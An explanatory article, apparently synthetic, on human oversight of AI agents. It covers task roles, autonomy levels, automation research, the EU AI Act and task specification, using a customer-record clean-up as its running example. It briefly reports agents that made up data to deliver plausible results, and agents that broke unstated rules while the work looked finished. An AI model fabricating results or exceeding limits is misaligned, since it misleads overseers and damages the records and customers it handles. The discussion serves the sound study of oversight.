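# Human-in-the-loop oversight of AI: specifying tasks, giving feedback and setting limits

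## The three roles people play when they oversee an AI system

Human oversight of AI means directing a system, judging what it produces and keeping it within bounds. With a chatbot that answers one question at a time, this mostly means reading the answer and deciding whether to use it. Oversight takes more work when the system can take actions, such as searching a database, changing files, sending messages or spending money. Companies now give such systems jobs with many steps, and the people responsible for those jobs see only part of what the system does.

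People who oversee an AI system play three roles. The **task originator** decides that the system should do a task and defines what counts as done. The **feedback provider** judges, corrects or redirects the work, during the task or afterward. The **constraint setter** limits what the system may do, use, spend or produce.

A small data clean-up job can involve all three roles. A firm holds 12,000 customer records, and some customers appear twice because two salespeople entered them separately or because a company changed its name. The sales manager asks an AI system to find the duplicates and merge them. The system proposes 600 merges. Each merge keeps one record, moves the other's orders and contact details into it, and deletes the other. If every merge joins a separate pair, the job affects 1,200 records and reduces the total to 11,400.

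The manager is the task originator, and the right result depends a good deal on what she says. Two branches of one company may share a name and a telephone number but pay separate invoices. Whether they are duplicates depends on how the firm does business, which no one can tell from the records alone. A colleague in accounts is the feedback provider. He reads the proposed merges, rejects those that would combine branches, and tells the system not to merge any pair with different invoice addresses. The database administrator is the constraint setter, who lets the system read every record but requires someone's approval before it can delete any, and bars it from writing to customers.

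The line between a goal and a limit can look arbitrary, since "merge the duplicates" and "lose no order history" could stand in the same sentence. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, keeps them apart formally. It specifies a system as Σ = ⟨S, A, R, C⟩, where S is what the system can observe, A the operations it may invoke, R the signal that drives its choices (in practice often a declared business objective or a scoring rule) and C the constraints. C has three parts:

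- Hard constraints, which no policy may violate. The system never deletes a record with an unpaid invoice.
- Soft constraints, which the system may violate at a declared cost. It should keep the older customer number, but can give it up if that costs little.
- Escalation constraints, conditions under which control must pass to a person. Two records with matching names and different tax numbers go to accounts.

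In the customer-record job, the manager supplies R and the administrator supplies most of C. An escalation constraint involves two of the roles, because the constraint setter writes it in advance and a feedback provider has to answer each time the condition occurs.

### What an agent does, and where people come in

An agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, emphasizes that an agent directs its own process and tool use, whereas older software follows a fixed script. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) treats a system as more agentic the more complex its goal and surroundings are, and the more adaptable and autonomous it is. The paper covers only agents that pursue "human-defined goals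 within human-defined environments", which assumes an originator and a constraint setter.

An agent works in a cycle. It plans, acts through a tool, reads the result and adjusts the plan, until it finishes the task or needs something from a person. In the customer-record job, the originator comes first, making the request that the agent plans from. Suppose the agent plans to compare names. It can query the database because the administrator, as constraint setter, gave it read access. That decision takes effect when the agent runs the query, even if the administrator is no longer there. The query returns far too many pairs, since many different customers have similar names, so the agent adds addresses and telephone numbers to the comparison and runs it again. After several rounds it has 600 pairs and stops to show them. It then reads the accounts colleague's corrections as it would any other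 result and uses them in its next plan.

Sometimes a person fills two roles with a single reply. In Anthropic's example, an agent files the receipts from a business trip, and the company's system flags a hotel charge above the nightly cap. The agent does not know the cap, so it asks whether it should fetch the expense policy from the shared drive. A person who says yes is giving feedback, because the answer redirects the work, and is also acting as a constraint setter, because the answer widens what the agent may read. People who answer such questions quickly may not notice that they have expanded the agent's access.

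The same post divides an agent into four components: the model, the harness (the model's instructions and guardrails), the tools, and the environment in which the agent runs. People can oversee the agent through any of these. A firm that buys its agent from a supplier can rarely change the model, so its constraint setter works mostly on the other three.

### In the loop and on the loop

With a **human in the loop**, the system needs a person's input at some point before its work can proceed or take effect. With a **human on the loop**, the system proceeds on its own while a person watches and can step in. The two differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If the agent needs the accounts colleague to approve its 600 merges and he is at lunch, the database stays as it was. If the agent merges without waiting and he is meant to be watching the log, the database changes while he is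 away.

One product can contain both arrangements. In Anthropic's applications, users can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so an agent can read a calendar freely but must ask before sending an invitation. This works for short tasks, but Anthropic reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to the prompts when a task takes dozens of actions. Its coding product therefore offers a mode that puts the user in the loop for the whole plan, which they review, edit and approve before anything happens. The user is then on the loop while the agent carries out the plan, and can still intervene. Anthropic says users tend to prefer judging the plan to approving each action, but it sells the product and the post gives no figures.

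Writers often use "human in the loop" more broadly. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) applies the term to data curation and model training as well as to approval steps. It also adopts a distinction between human in the loop, where the AI drives the decisions and calls on people selectively, and "AI in the loop", where a person decides and the AI only assists. A manager who takes a list of likely duplicates from the system and merges them herself is an example of AI in the loop, not human in the loop. Her risk is that she misreads or over-trusts the list, whereas with an agent the system itself may take the wrong action.

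### Feedback on a task and feedback for training

The word "feedback" also covers two activities with different effects. Feedback on a task changes the current work but not the model. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a person's corrections go into the agent's context, the text available to the model as it works, and can change the plan. Once the accounts colleague has explained the rule about invoice addresses, the agent can apply it to the rest of the 600 pairs. An agent that starts on the supplier records next month will lack the rule unless someone has saved it where that agent will read it.

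Feedback for training changes the model, and the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses a large collection of these marks to train a second model that scores answers, so that preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. The developer then adjusts the first model's parameters in many small steps so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This normally happens before the firm with the 12,000 records opens an account, and the raters know nothing about its branches or invoices.

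A single act can serve both purposes. Cheng, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping the Design Space of Human-AI Interaction in Text Summarization*, reviewed 70 papers on systems that help people produce text. In two of the five kinds of interaction they found, a person settles the final text by picking one of several drafts or editing a draft. The system's developer may then reuse the choice or the edit as training data. So whether the merges that the accounts colleague strikes out help train a later model depends on what the supplier keeps. Training also affects how the agent behaves during a task. Anthropic says that it places Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces pausing rather than assuming, which should affect how often the agent later asks the manager a question.

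### One person or several

A sole trader with a customer list would hold all three roles, writing the request, setting the permissions and reading the result. In a larger organisation, a user, an administrator and a reviewer divide them. Cheng and Cheng argue that software should work out who ought to take each decision when it arises: a manager in the right reporting line for a payment, a designated officer for a compliance question, a specialist for a technical one. The roles also split further in practice, and research on software developers who supervise coding agents distinguishes four forms of oversight work.

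When one person fills all three roles, any misunderstanding behind the request will probably also affect how they read the results. When several people divide the work, the reviewer may never have seen the request. The accounts colleague, for example, knows about the branches but may not know that the manager wanted the clean-up for a mailing, which needs only one letter per address.

The obvious remedy is to write the roles down. In *From Prompts to Context*, Lê, Abel and Laforge (2026) built a formal vocabulary for doing so, with separate classes for tasks, feedback loops and constraints. On 12 tasks from a software project, they compared ordinary prompts with prompts that drew on the vocabulary. Outputs from the ordinary prompts explicitly named 8 of 32 assignments of a role to a person or system, while outputs from the enriched prompts named all 32. This result was nearly guaranteed,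 because the enriched prompts supplied the items being counted, and the researchers call the comparison preliminary. It also doesn't show whether the work got better. The low figure for ordinary prompts is still useful because it suggests that little record of who was responsible for what survives unless someone deliberately keeps one.

### What the older research on automation adds

The roles of originator and feedback provider were described before today's AI systems existed. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) expected people to set the goals, determine the criteria and perform the evaluations in a close partnership with computers. He did not list setting limits, perhaps because the computers of 1960 could do little that needed limiting.

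*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out a scale of ten levels of automation. It came from undersea work, where divers were reaching the limit of the depths they could survive and nobody could yet build a robot to work down there alone. Engineers therefore let a computer control a mechanical arm for short stretches and left the judgement to an operator on the surface. The operator could program the arm to take a nut off a bolt, with a force reading to show when the nut had come free, and could take over by pulling on the control stick. The scale runs from the person doing nearly everything to the computer deciding, acting, and informing the person only if it decides to. The person goes from being in the loop at level five, where the computer acts if the person approves, to being on the loop at level six, where it acts unless the person stops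 it in time. Later authors have drawn up other scales, including one of five levels for AI agents.

A single number doesn't show which part of the work the machine has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions, and a designer can choose how far to automate each one independently. The customer-record job divides among them as follows.

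| Function | In the customer-record job | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Reading 12,000 records | The agent |
| Analysing it | Comparing records and finding likely pairs | The agent |
| Deciding | Choosing which pairs to merge | The agent proposes 600, a person accepts or rejects |
| Acting | Merging and deleting | The agent, after approval |

In this arrangement, the person still makes the decision but no longer does the reading and comparing it depends on. Parasuraman and colleagues argued that designers should judge such a choice first by how it affects human performance, and then by how reliable the automation is and how serious its errors would be. In their view, automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it.

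Researchers were already worried in the early 1980s about what automation was turning people's work into. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described a growing class of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on process plants and flight decks, explained why such jobs are so hard to do well.

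Her argument starts with the designer, who thinks operators are unreliable and automates whatever he can. The operator keeps the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection for which he gets little support. He also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, and skill decays without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. An experienced operator who only monitors for long enough loses this skill and performs like an inexperienced one. Knowledge fades too, because people easily retrieve only what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what follows. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process, which manual operators used to acquire by coming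 in a quarter to half an hour before their shift. And he has to take over when something has gone wrong and the situation calls for more skill than usual.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Alarms help, but someone must notice when an alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not ensure attention either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge calls checking the computer's decisions "an impossible task". The firm installed the computer because it decides faster than the operator and weighs more factors, so the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, and if the firm brought in the computer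 because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail.

She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. She recommends that operators control the process manually for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impossible. She also recommends that computers make decisions by methods and at a speed the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. Finally, she wants machines to fail obviously, because automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too late to save the process.

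Bainbridge reasoned from other people's studies of physical plant, and not all of it applies to office work. The accounts colleague can safely take a day over the 600 merges, so the points about reaction time and warming up before a shift matter less to him. Hidden failure matters more, if anything, because a wrong merge replaces two records with one that looks normal. The point about practice applies to him almost unchanged. If the firm lets the agent merge the obvious pairs by itself, he will be left with the harder cases, such as branches, renamed companies, and a father and son at one address. After a year, he will have handled very few ordinary records against which to judge an odd one.

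## Deciding what to hand over and who holds each role

Before the sales manager writes a request about her 12,000 customer records, she has to decide whether to give the job to an agent at all, how much it may do without her, and who is responsible if a customer receives someone else's invoice. Later steps can only partly repair a poor decision. For example, having a colleague review all the proposed merges helps little if he lacks the knowledge to judge them or if checking takes longer than the original job.

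### Four criteria for delegating

The stakes are the harm that a mistake could do. If the agent merges the records of two branches that pay separately, one branch gets the other's bills and perhaps sees its prices, which is embarrassing but usually settled with a phone call. If the agent used the same method on a hospital's patient records, it could move one person's allergy into another person's file. The manager has to judge each use separately because she can learn little about the possible harm from the method alone.

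It is often easier to make an action reversible than to lower its stakes. Each merge deletes a record, so the firm can undo it only from a copy. Even then, undoing gets harder with time, because once the merged customer has placed three new orders, someone has to work out which branch placed each one. If the firm marks the second record inactive for three months instead of deleting it, a wrong merge is much easier to fix and the manager can hand over more.

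The time needed for checking is easy to underestimate. The manager wants help because 12,000 records form about 72 million possible pairs. If judging one proposed pair takes two minutes, judging 600 takes 20 hours, but that covers only the pairs the agent proposed. Looking for duplicates it missed means repeating much of the job.

The person checking may also need to see how the result was produced. Doshi and Moore (2025), in *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor*, distinguish auditing the output from auditing the process behind it. In their example, an AI system writes code for an economic model of a market. The code may run without errors and still contain wrong assumptions about how the market clears, so someone has to check the assumptions as well as whether the code runs. In the customer-record job, the accounts colleague could approve 600 plausible merges without learning that the agent never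 looked at invoice addresses.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much checking can slow people down. The researchers recorded 48 professionals and four agent set-ups doing the same 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents finished at least 88% faster than the professionals and cost at least 90% less. But when the professionals used AI to automate their work, they became 17.7% slower, largely because they spent more time verifying and debugging. Those who fitted AI into their usual way of working became 24.3% more efficient. The agents' work was also worse than the professionals', and they sometimes made up data to deliver a plausible result, which makes checking slower.

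These figures come from 2025 agents, and newer ones may need less correction. The professionals also chose their own tools, so those who automated may have differed from the others or been doing different tasks. Still, a firm that budgets by the agent's speed and ignores the reviewer's hours will overestimate its savings.

The last criterion is the competence of the person who will oversee the work. The manager can tell whether a list suits a mailing, but her colleague in accounts is the one who knows which branches pay separately. If neither of them knew, adding an approval step would mean that someone approved the work without being able to judge it.

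Together, the four criteria usually divide a job into parts. Pairs with the same tax number and invoice address are easy to check, and the firm can undo a merge if it keeps the old records, so the manager can delegate these and review a sample. The accounts colleague needs to look at possible branches. The manager might keep customers with a disputed invoice out of the job, since a mistake there could damage the firm's legal position and there are few enough to handle by hand.

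### How much independence to give

Once the manager has decided to delegate, she has to choose how involved to be. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five levels, each named after the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers meant it to operate without user involvement. The last column applies their levels to the customer records.

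| Level | The user's role | What the user does | In the customer-record job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, calling on the agent for help | The manager hunts for duplicates and asks the agent to compare two records |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over any part | She handles the large accounts, the agent handles the rest, and both edit one list |
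| 3 | Consultant | Gives expertise and preferences while the agent leads | The agent runs the clean-up and asks how the firm treats branches |
| 4 | Approver | Responds only when the agent is stuck or needs sign-off | The agent chooses its own rule for branches and asks before deleting |
| 5 | Observer | Watches a log and can switch the agent off | The agent merges and deletes, and she reads what it did |

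Levels three and four are easy to confuse because the agent asks questions at both. A level-three agent asks an open question, such as what the user wants from a report, before it decides. A level-four agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. The manager will probably stop and think if the agent asks "How should I treat branches?", but she may just say yes to "I will merge branches that share a telephone number. Proceed?" Feng and colleagues list this kind of rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of level four.

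They also suggest level one for high-stakes work that demands expertise, and for people who are still learning a skill. Level two suits jobs with some tasks that the agent can't do reliably or that people want to keep doing themselves. Level four suits work with many minor decisions. They are wary of level five, because small errors can compound over many steps, but they see a case for it in a sealed test environment, or where the material is so complex that a person's intervention would make the result worse.

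Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from what it is able to do. Developers can have a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to carry out intended actions, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent with only a calculator has little agency but high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. So the database administrator can reduce the agent's agency by withholding the delete tool, while the manager decides how often it must consult her.

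*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts these levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. But the level alone is a poor measure of danger. Feng and colleagues compare a level-five agent that can earn money by itself with a level-four agent that can do so once a user clicks "approve". The two carry similar risks if the user always approves.

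Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its tools and surroundings. To find that level, a tester would first run the agent without help, then add approvals, then consultation, and so on until it passed a set score. This test fits poorly with their main claim, which defines autonomy by how an agent was designed. It measures capability, as the least help an agent needs to succeed. A strong agent built to ask about every merge might pass without help and be rated level five.

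### Matching the arrangement to risk and complexity

Feng and colleagues describe the options but leave the choice to the developer. Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, try to derive that choice from the task. They rate risk and complexity at three levels each, giving nine combinations. Higher risk calls for more human involvement, while higher complexity changes what the AI contributes and gives people more of the initiative.

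The scheme is clearest at the extremes of complexity and risk. An AI system can do simple, low-risk tasks by itself. On complex, low-risk tasks, such as brainstorming, people and AI work as partners. Simple, high-risk tasks, such as dispensing medication, need close supervision even if the system rarely errs. For complex, high-risk decisions, a person leads and the AI takes an "adversarial" role, looking for weaknesses in the person's reasoning. In the customer-record job, the accounts colleague could first decide whether two companies are the same, and the agent could then present the best evidence that he is wrong.

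The adversarial role has no counterpart among Feng's five levels. It addresses a problem they leave open, which is that a person who begins with the agent's proposal may simply accept it. Someone who has to decide first does some thinking before seeing the agent's view.

The scheme is weaker on intermediate-risk tasks. Afroogh and colleagues cite healthcare research by Dai and Singh, who found that AI worked best as a first screen for low-risk patients and as a second opinion for high-risk ones. For patients in between, where uncertainty was greatest, leaving AI out was sometimes best. Afroogh and colleagues treat this as evidence about intermediate-risk tasks in general, but a patient's risk of illness is different from the harm a mistake in a task could do. They also recommend AI assistance for intermediate-risk work such as basic financial transactions, and say that no task justifies excluding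 AI completely, which contradicts the finding they cite.

What the people affected want also matters in their scheme. Parents may prefer to read bedtime stories themselves even if a machine could do it, and patients may want a nurse's company as well as a correct diagnosis. The manager might have a similar reason to call her ten oldest customers herself about their records.

### What experiments show about people and AI together

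These schemes assume that a person and an AI system will do better together than apart, if someone arranges the work well. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this assumption against published experiments. They searched for studies from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured how people alone, AI alone and the two together performed on the same task. They found 106 experiments in 74 papers, which yielded 370 comparisons.

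They asked two questions of this material. The easier test is whether the combination beats people alone, which they call human augmentation. The harder test, human-AI synergy, is whether it beats both. If H, AI and HAI stand for the performance of people, the system and the combination, synergy requires

HAI > max(H, AI).

The meta-analysis pooled experiments with different measures by using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

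The combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, an organisation would have scored higher by using only the better performer. That is a demanding baseline because it assumes the organisation already knows which one is better.

The combinations did worse than the better performer by 0.27 in decision tasks, where people chose among options or gave a number, and better by 0.19 in creation tasks, where people produced open-ended content such as text. The difference between the two task types was statistically significant, but the gain in creation tasks was not distinguishable from zero, and only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creation. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks offer more work to divide between the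 person and the system because they mix parts that need insight with routine filling-in. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the system each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the answers.

An even larger difference came from who was better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One research group used the same set-up for several tasks, two of which show the pattern:

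| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the system. In the hotel task, people did little better than guessing, so when they overruled the AI they often replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. This is the strongest evidence for treating the overseer's competence as a criterion. The accounts colleague is like the bird-watchers, because he has information about branches that the agent lacks. A temporary worker with the same screen and approve button would probably be more like the hotel judges.

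These systems included simple statistical models, image and text classifiers, and simulated systems whose answers the experimenters controlled. Most were not agents, and few resembled today's chatbots. In more than 95% of cases, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about a system that carries out a long job and asks for help along the way. They also mostly measured average accuracy, which gives no special weight to a rare disaster.

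Dividing a task between people and AI helps only if each gets the part it does better. Just three experiments assigned the parts in advance. In one, physical therapists corrected the features an AI system used to assess patients. The system's assessments were then 93% accurate, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the system alone. In another, a model kept the images it predicted it would classify better than a person and passed the rest to people. Accuracy reached 84%, well above either alone. In the third, people who edited AI summaries produced worse summaries than people who wrote their own (5.5 out of 7 against 5.8).

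Research on generative AI has since produced a much larger set of experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier review. As in that review, combinations beat people alone, by 0.53, but lost to the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons from 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. Removing outlying experiments reduced the loss to 0.20. Combinations that divided the labour did better on both measures, but the researchers call this finding exploratory because experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways too.

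The 2026 review is also an example of delegation. AI agents searched the literature, judged which papers qualified and extracted the numbers, following a plan the researchers had registered in advance. The researchers then checked 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions it sampled and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. The researchers describe their own checks as a sanity check and want larger independent ones. The review's agreement with the 2024 review, which people carried out, is some reassurance that the agents didn't go badly wrong.

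### Letting the AI lead

If people lower the performance of a system that is better than they are, one response is to have the system coordinate the work instead. *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which the AI runs the job and calls on a person much as it would call a database. The system keeps a profile of each person's skills, knowledge and decision-making authority. It breaks the task into steps and judges at each step whether it needs something from the person. In the customer-record job, it would ask the accounts colleague about branches and the manager about the mailing, and neither would have to coordinate the work.

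Tang and colleagues tested the design on 32 people aged 21 to 35. Half planned trips within a budget and half outlined stories. Each person did two similar tasks, one with Human Tool and one with an ordinary assistant that they had to direct themselves. Both ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and had the same time limit.

The AI-led version produced better travel plans and stories. Its travel plans scored 86.7% for accuracy, compared with 72.7% for the ordinary assistant. An AI grader gave its stories 68.4 points, compared with 58.6, and human raters also preferred them. Story writers reported less mental effort with the AI-led version, at 70.6 compared with 87.9 on a standard scale. Travel planners also reported less, but the difference was not statistically significant.

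The result is promising, but it doesn't show that AI leadership caused the gain. Human Tool combines the profile, step-by-step questions and a friendlier tone, and any of these might have helped. Good questions from an assistant might also help a person who leads the work. The test didn't include the AI working alone, so it can't show synergy in Vaccaro's sense. Tang and colleagues report only their significant results, and participants had no money or customers at stake. Some participants felt "carried along" by the guidance, and the researchers suggest adding light checkpoints.

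A larger experiment gives a reason to keep people in charge of some creative work. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, randomly assigned 486 people to work on ideas with a language model in one of three ways. In two, the person led and the model offered suggestions or questions. In the third, the model rewrote the idea by itself. The rewriting improved quality substantially, but it made people's ideas more alike and left people feeling that the ideas were less their own. The person-led versions also improved quality, without either of these effects. The loss of variety should concern a firm that wants fifty different product ideas, though it may not matter to one that needs a single good slogan.

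AI-led work also changes who has to notice that a question needs asking. A manager directing an agent may remember halfway through that some customers have moved abroad, but an agent in charge will ask about this only if it recognises that it needs to know. For jobs like the clean-up, a reasonable compromise is to let the agent manage the order of the work while the manager keeps control of the goal and the colleague can raise a problem without being asked.

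### Who chooses the questions in AI research

The role of task originator may be the hardest to hand over, and companies are pushing furthest to do so in AI research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that people still set the company's research priorities. This is OpenAI's account of its own work. It describes a division of labour much like the manager's, in which people choose the problem and the system carries out a defined piece of it.

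An outside test suggests why that division persists. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power, and those researchers graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

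People had already chosen the questions, so the test did not measure whether agents can pick good ones. It showed that agents had difficulty deciding which experiment would settle an open-ended question and when a disappointing result meant that the approach was wrong. Two papers are too few to support a general claim, and the agents may improve quickly. For now, the test is a reason not to assume that a system that can carry out every step can also decide what the steps should be.

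### Who answers for the result

Giving an agent a task doesn't transfer responsibility for it, because an agent can't compensate a customer or lose its job. In the customer-record job, the manager is responsible for the decision to run the clean-up and for its purpose, and the administrator is responsible for what the agent could access. The accounts colleague is responsible for the merges he approved, as long as he had the information and time to judge them. If the firm gives him one hour to review 600 merges, he has six seconds for each, and whoever set that limit should be responsible for the errors he misses.

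European law makes part of this arrangement compulsory for some systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants, scoring people for credit or helping officials examine asylum claims. Merging a sales database would not normally count. The company that provides a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to:

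- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output with less scrutiny than it warrants
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits face a stricter rule. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the work.

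These duties do not apply yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks such requirements can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that the evidence suggests people can't perform the oversight the policies expect. He argued that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to flawed or controversial systems, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. Blame then moves from the officials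 who bought the system and the company that built it to a front-line worker who had little chance of catching the error.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. He also wants the public to be able to review that case before the agency adopts the system. Requiring human review would no longer be enough to make a doubtful system acceptable, but Green doesn't conclude that agencies should let algorithms decide alone.

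Defenders of mandates can reply that dropping the requirement would leave the flawed system in place, and a rejected loan applicant would have nobody with the power to reverse the decision. They can also cite Vaccaro and colleagues, who accept that people may be worth including even when AI is better on average, provided they reduce the number of rare but very serious errors. Article 14 also addresses part of Green's complaint about blame, since it puts the design duty on the provider and identifies automation bias as a danger.

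But an overseer can be aware of a bias and still fail to resist it, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. The disagreement is largely about whether overseers actually stop bad decisions without overturning too many good ones, which an organisation can test. The hotel-review result shows that a person can lower accuracy while appearing to supervise, though the same arrangement can work when the person knows the subject, as in the bird result. These results favour Green's demand for evidence before adoption, and they are compatible with keeping the mandate. Before relying on its staff to protect real applicants, a lender could have them review a batch of past applications with known outcomes, including some with deliberately wrong AI recommendations.

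## Specifying the task

Once the manager has decided to hand over the clean-up, she has to tell the agent what she wants. A **specification** states a task's goal, context, limits and test of completion. It can be a paragraph typed into a chat window or a long document that several people approve. Misunderstandings are easiest to correct at this point, because the agent hasn't changed anything yet.

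### The parts of a usable specification

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a specification into goal, context and constraints. The goal is the final state the person wants and whatever the agent has to deliver. Context is what the agent needs to know or use, such as which source of data to trust. Constraints cover which actions the agent may take, whose approval it needs and what it must preserve. In practice it also helps to write out a few examples and a test of completion. *AM-Bench* counts the test as part of the goal, but people easily leave it out.

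Suppose the manager types "Merge the duplicates." The agent then has to decide for itself what a duplicate is, which record to keep, and when to stop. A fuller request might read:

> We are writing to all our customers next month. Merge records that belong to the same paying customer, and give me a mailing list with one entry per postal address. Many duplicates exist because two salespeople entered the same customer or a company changed its name. Branches with different invoice addresses are separate customers, even if they share a name and telephone number. For example, "Hartley Ltd" and "Hartley Limited" with the same tax number and invoice address are duplicates, but Hartley's Leeds and York branches are not. Leave out anyone with a disputed invoice, and do not contact customers. You are done when every order from the old records appears in exactly one active record, and no two active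 records outside the disputed accounts share both a tax number and an invoice address.

Each addition rules out a particular wrong result.

| Part | What the manager added | Wrong result it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | One record per paying customer, one letter per address | The agent merges two branches so that they get one letter |
| Context | Why duplicates exist, and what the invoice address means | The agent misses renamed companies, or relies on telephone numbers |
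| Out of scope | Disputed invoices, contact with customers | The agent alters records the firm needs in a dispute, or emails customers to check their details |
| Examples | One pair to merge and one to keep apart | The agent applies the branch rule to "Ltd" and "Limited" |
| Test of completion | Every order kept once, no matching pairs left | The agent stops after the easy cases, or loses orders along the way |

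The purpose matters more than the manager might expect, because she can get one letter per address from a list without merging any branches. If she had mentioned the mailing only afterward, the firm might have unnecessarily combined customers that are invoiced separately.

This request is still only a set of instructions to the model. The database administrator can also enforce some of them through permissions, for instance by blocking outgoing email.

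### What happens when a part is missing

A request is **underspecified** when it leaves open a choice that affects the result. Many open choices are harmless. The manager doesn't care whether the agent compares names or addresses first, as long as it finds the same pairs.

The gaps that do matter take different forms, and *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from database work. A request to count "quick pit stops" lacks a necessary fact, the time below which a stop counts as quick. A request about "countries in the Middle East" is ambiguous because people draw that list differently. A request for statistics on schools in northern California contradicts itself if it then names southern ones.

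Huang and colleagues measured how gaps in a task's specification affect an agent's work. They took 48 computer tasks, such as setting access permissions on a directory or preparing a sales report, and wrote seven versions of each. One version had full information. In the other six, the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. They tested five 2026 models in each of four harnesses (the software around the model) and ran each combination three times, for 20,160 runs. They scored every run against the full specification, including rules the agent had never seen.

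| What the agent received | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

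When the constraints were missing, agents finished as often as they did with full information, but no run both finished and kept to the rules. This is partly due to the design, because the tasks included tools that broke the rules and the agents weren't told to avoid them. A new employee might have done the same. Missing constraints are still dangerous because the work looks finished. A manager can usually see when an agent with no goal has failed, but may not notice that an agent has merged the disputed accounts, because the database looks tidy.

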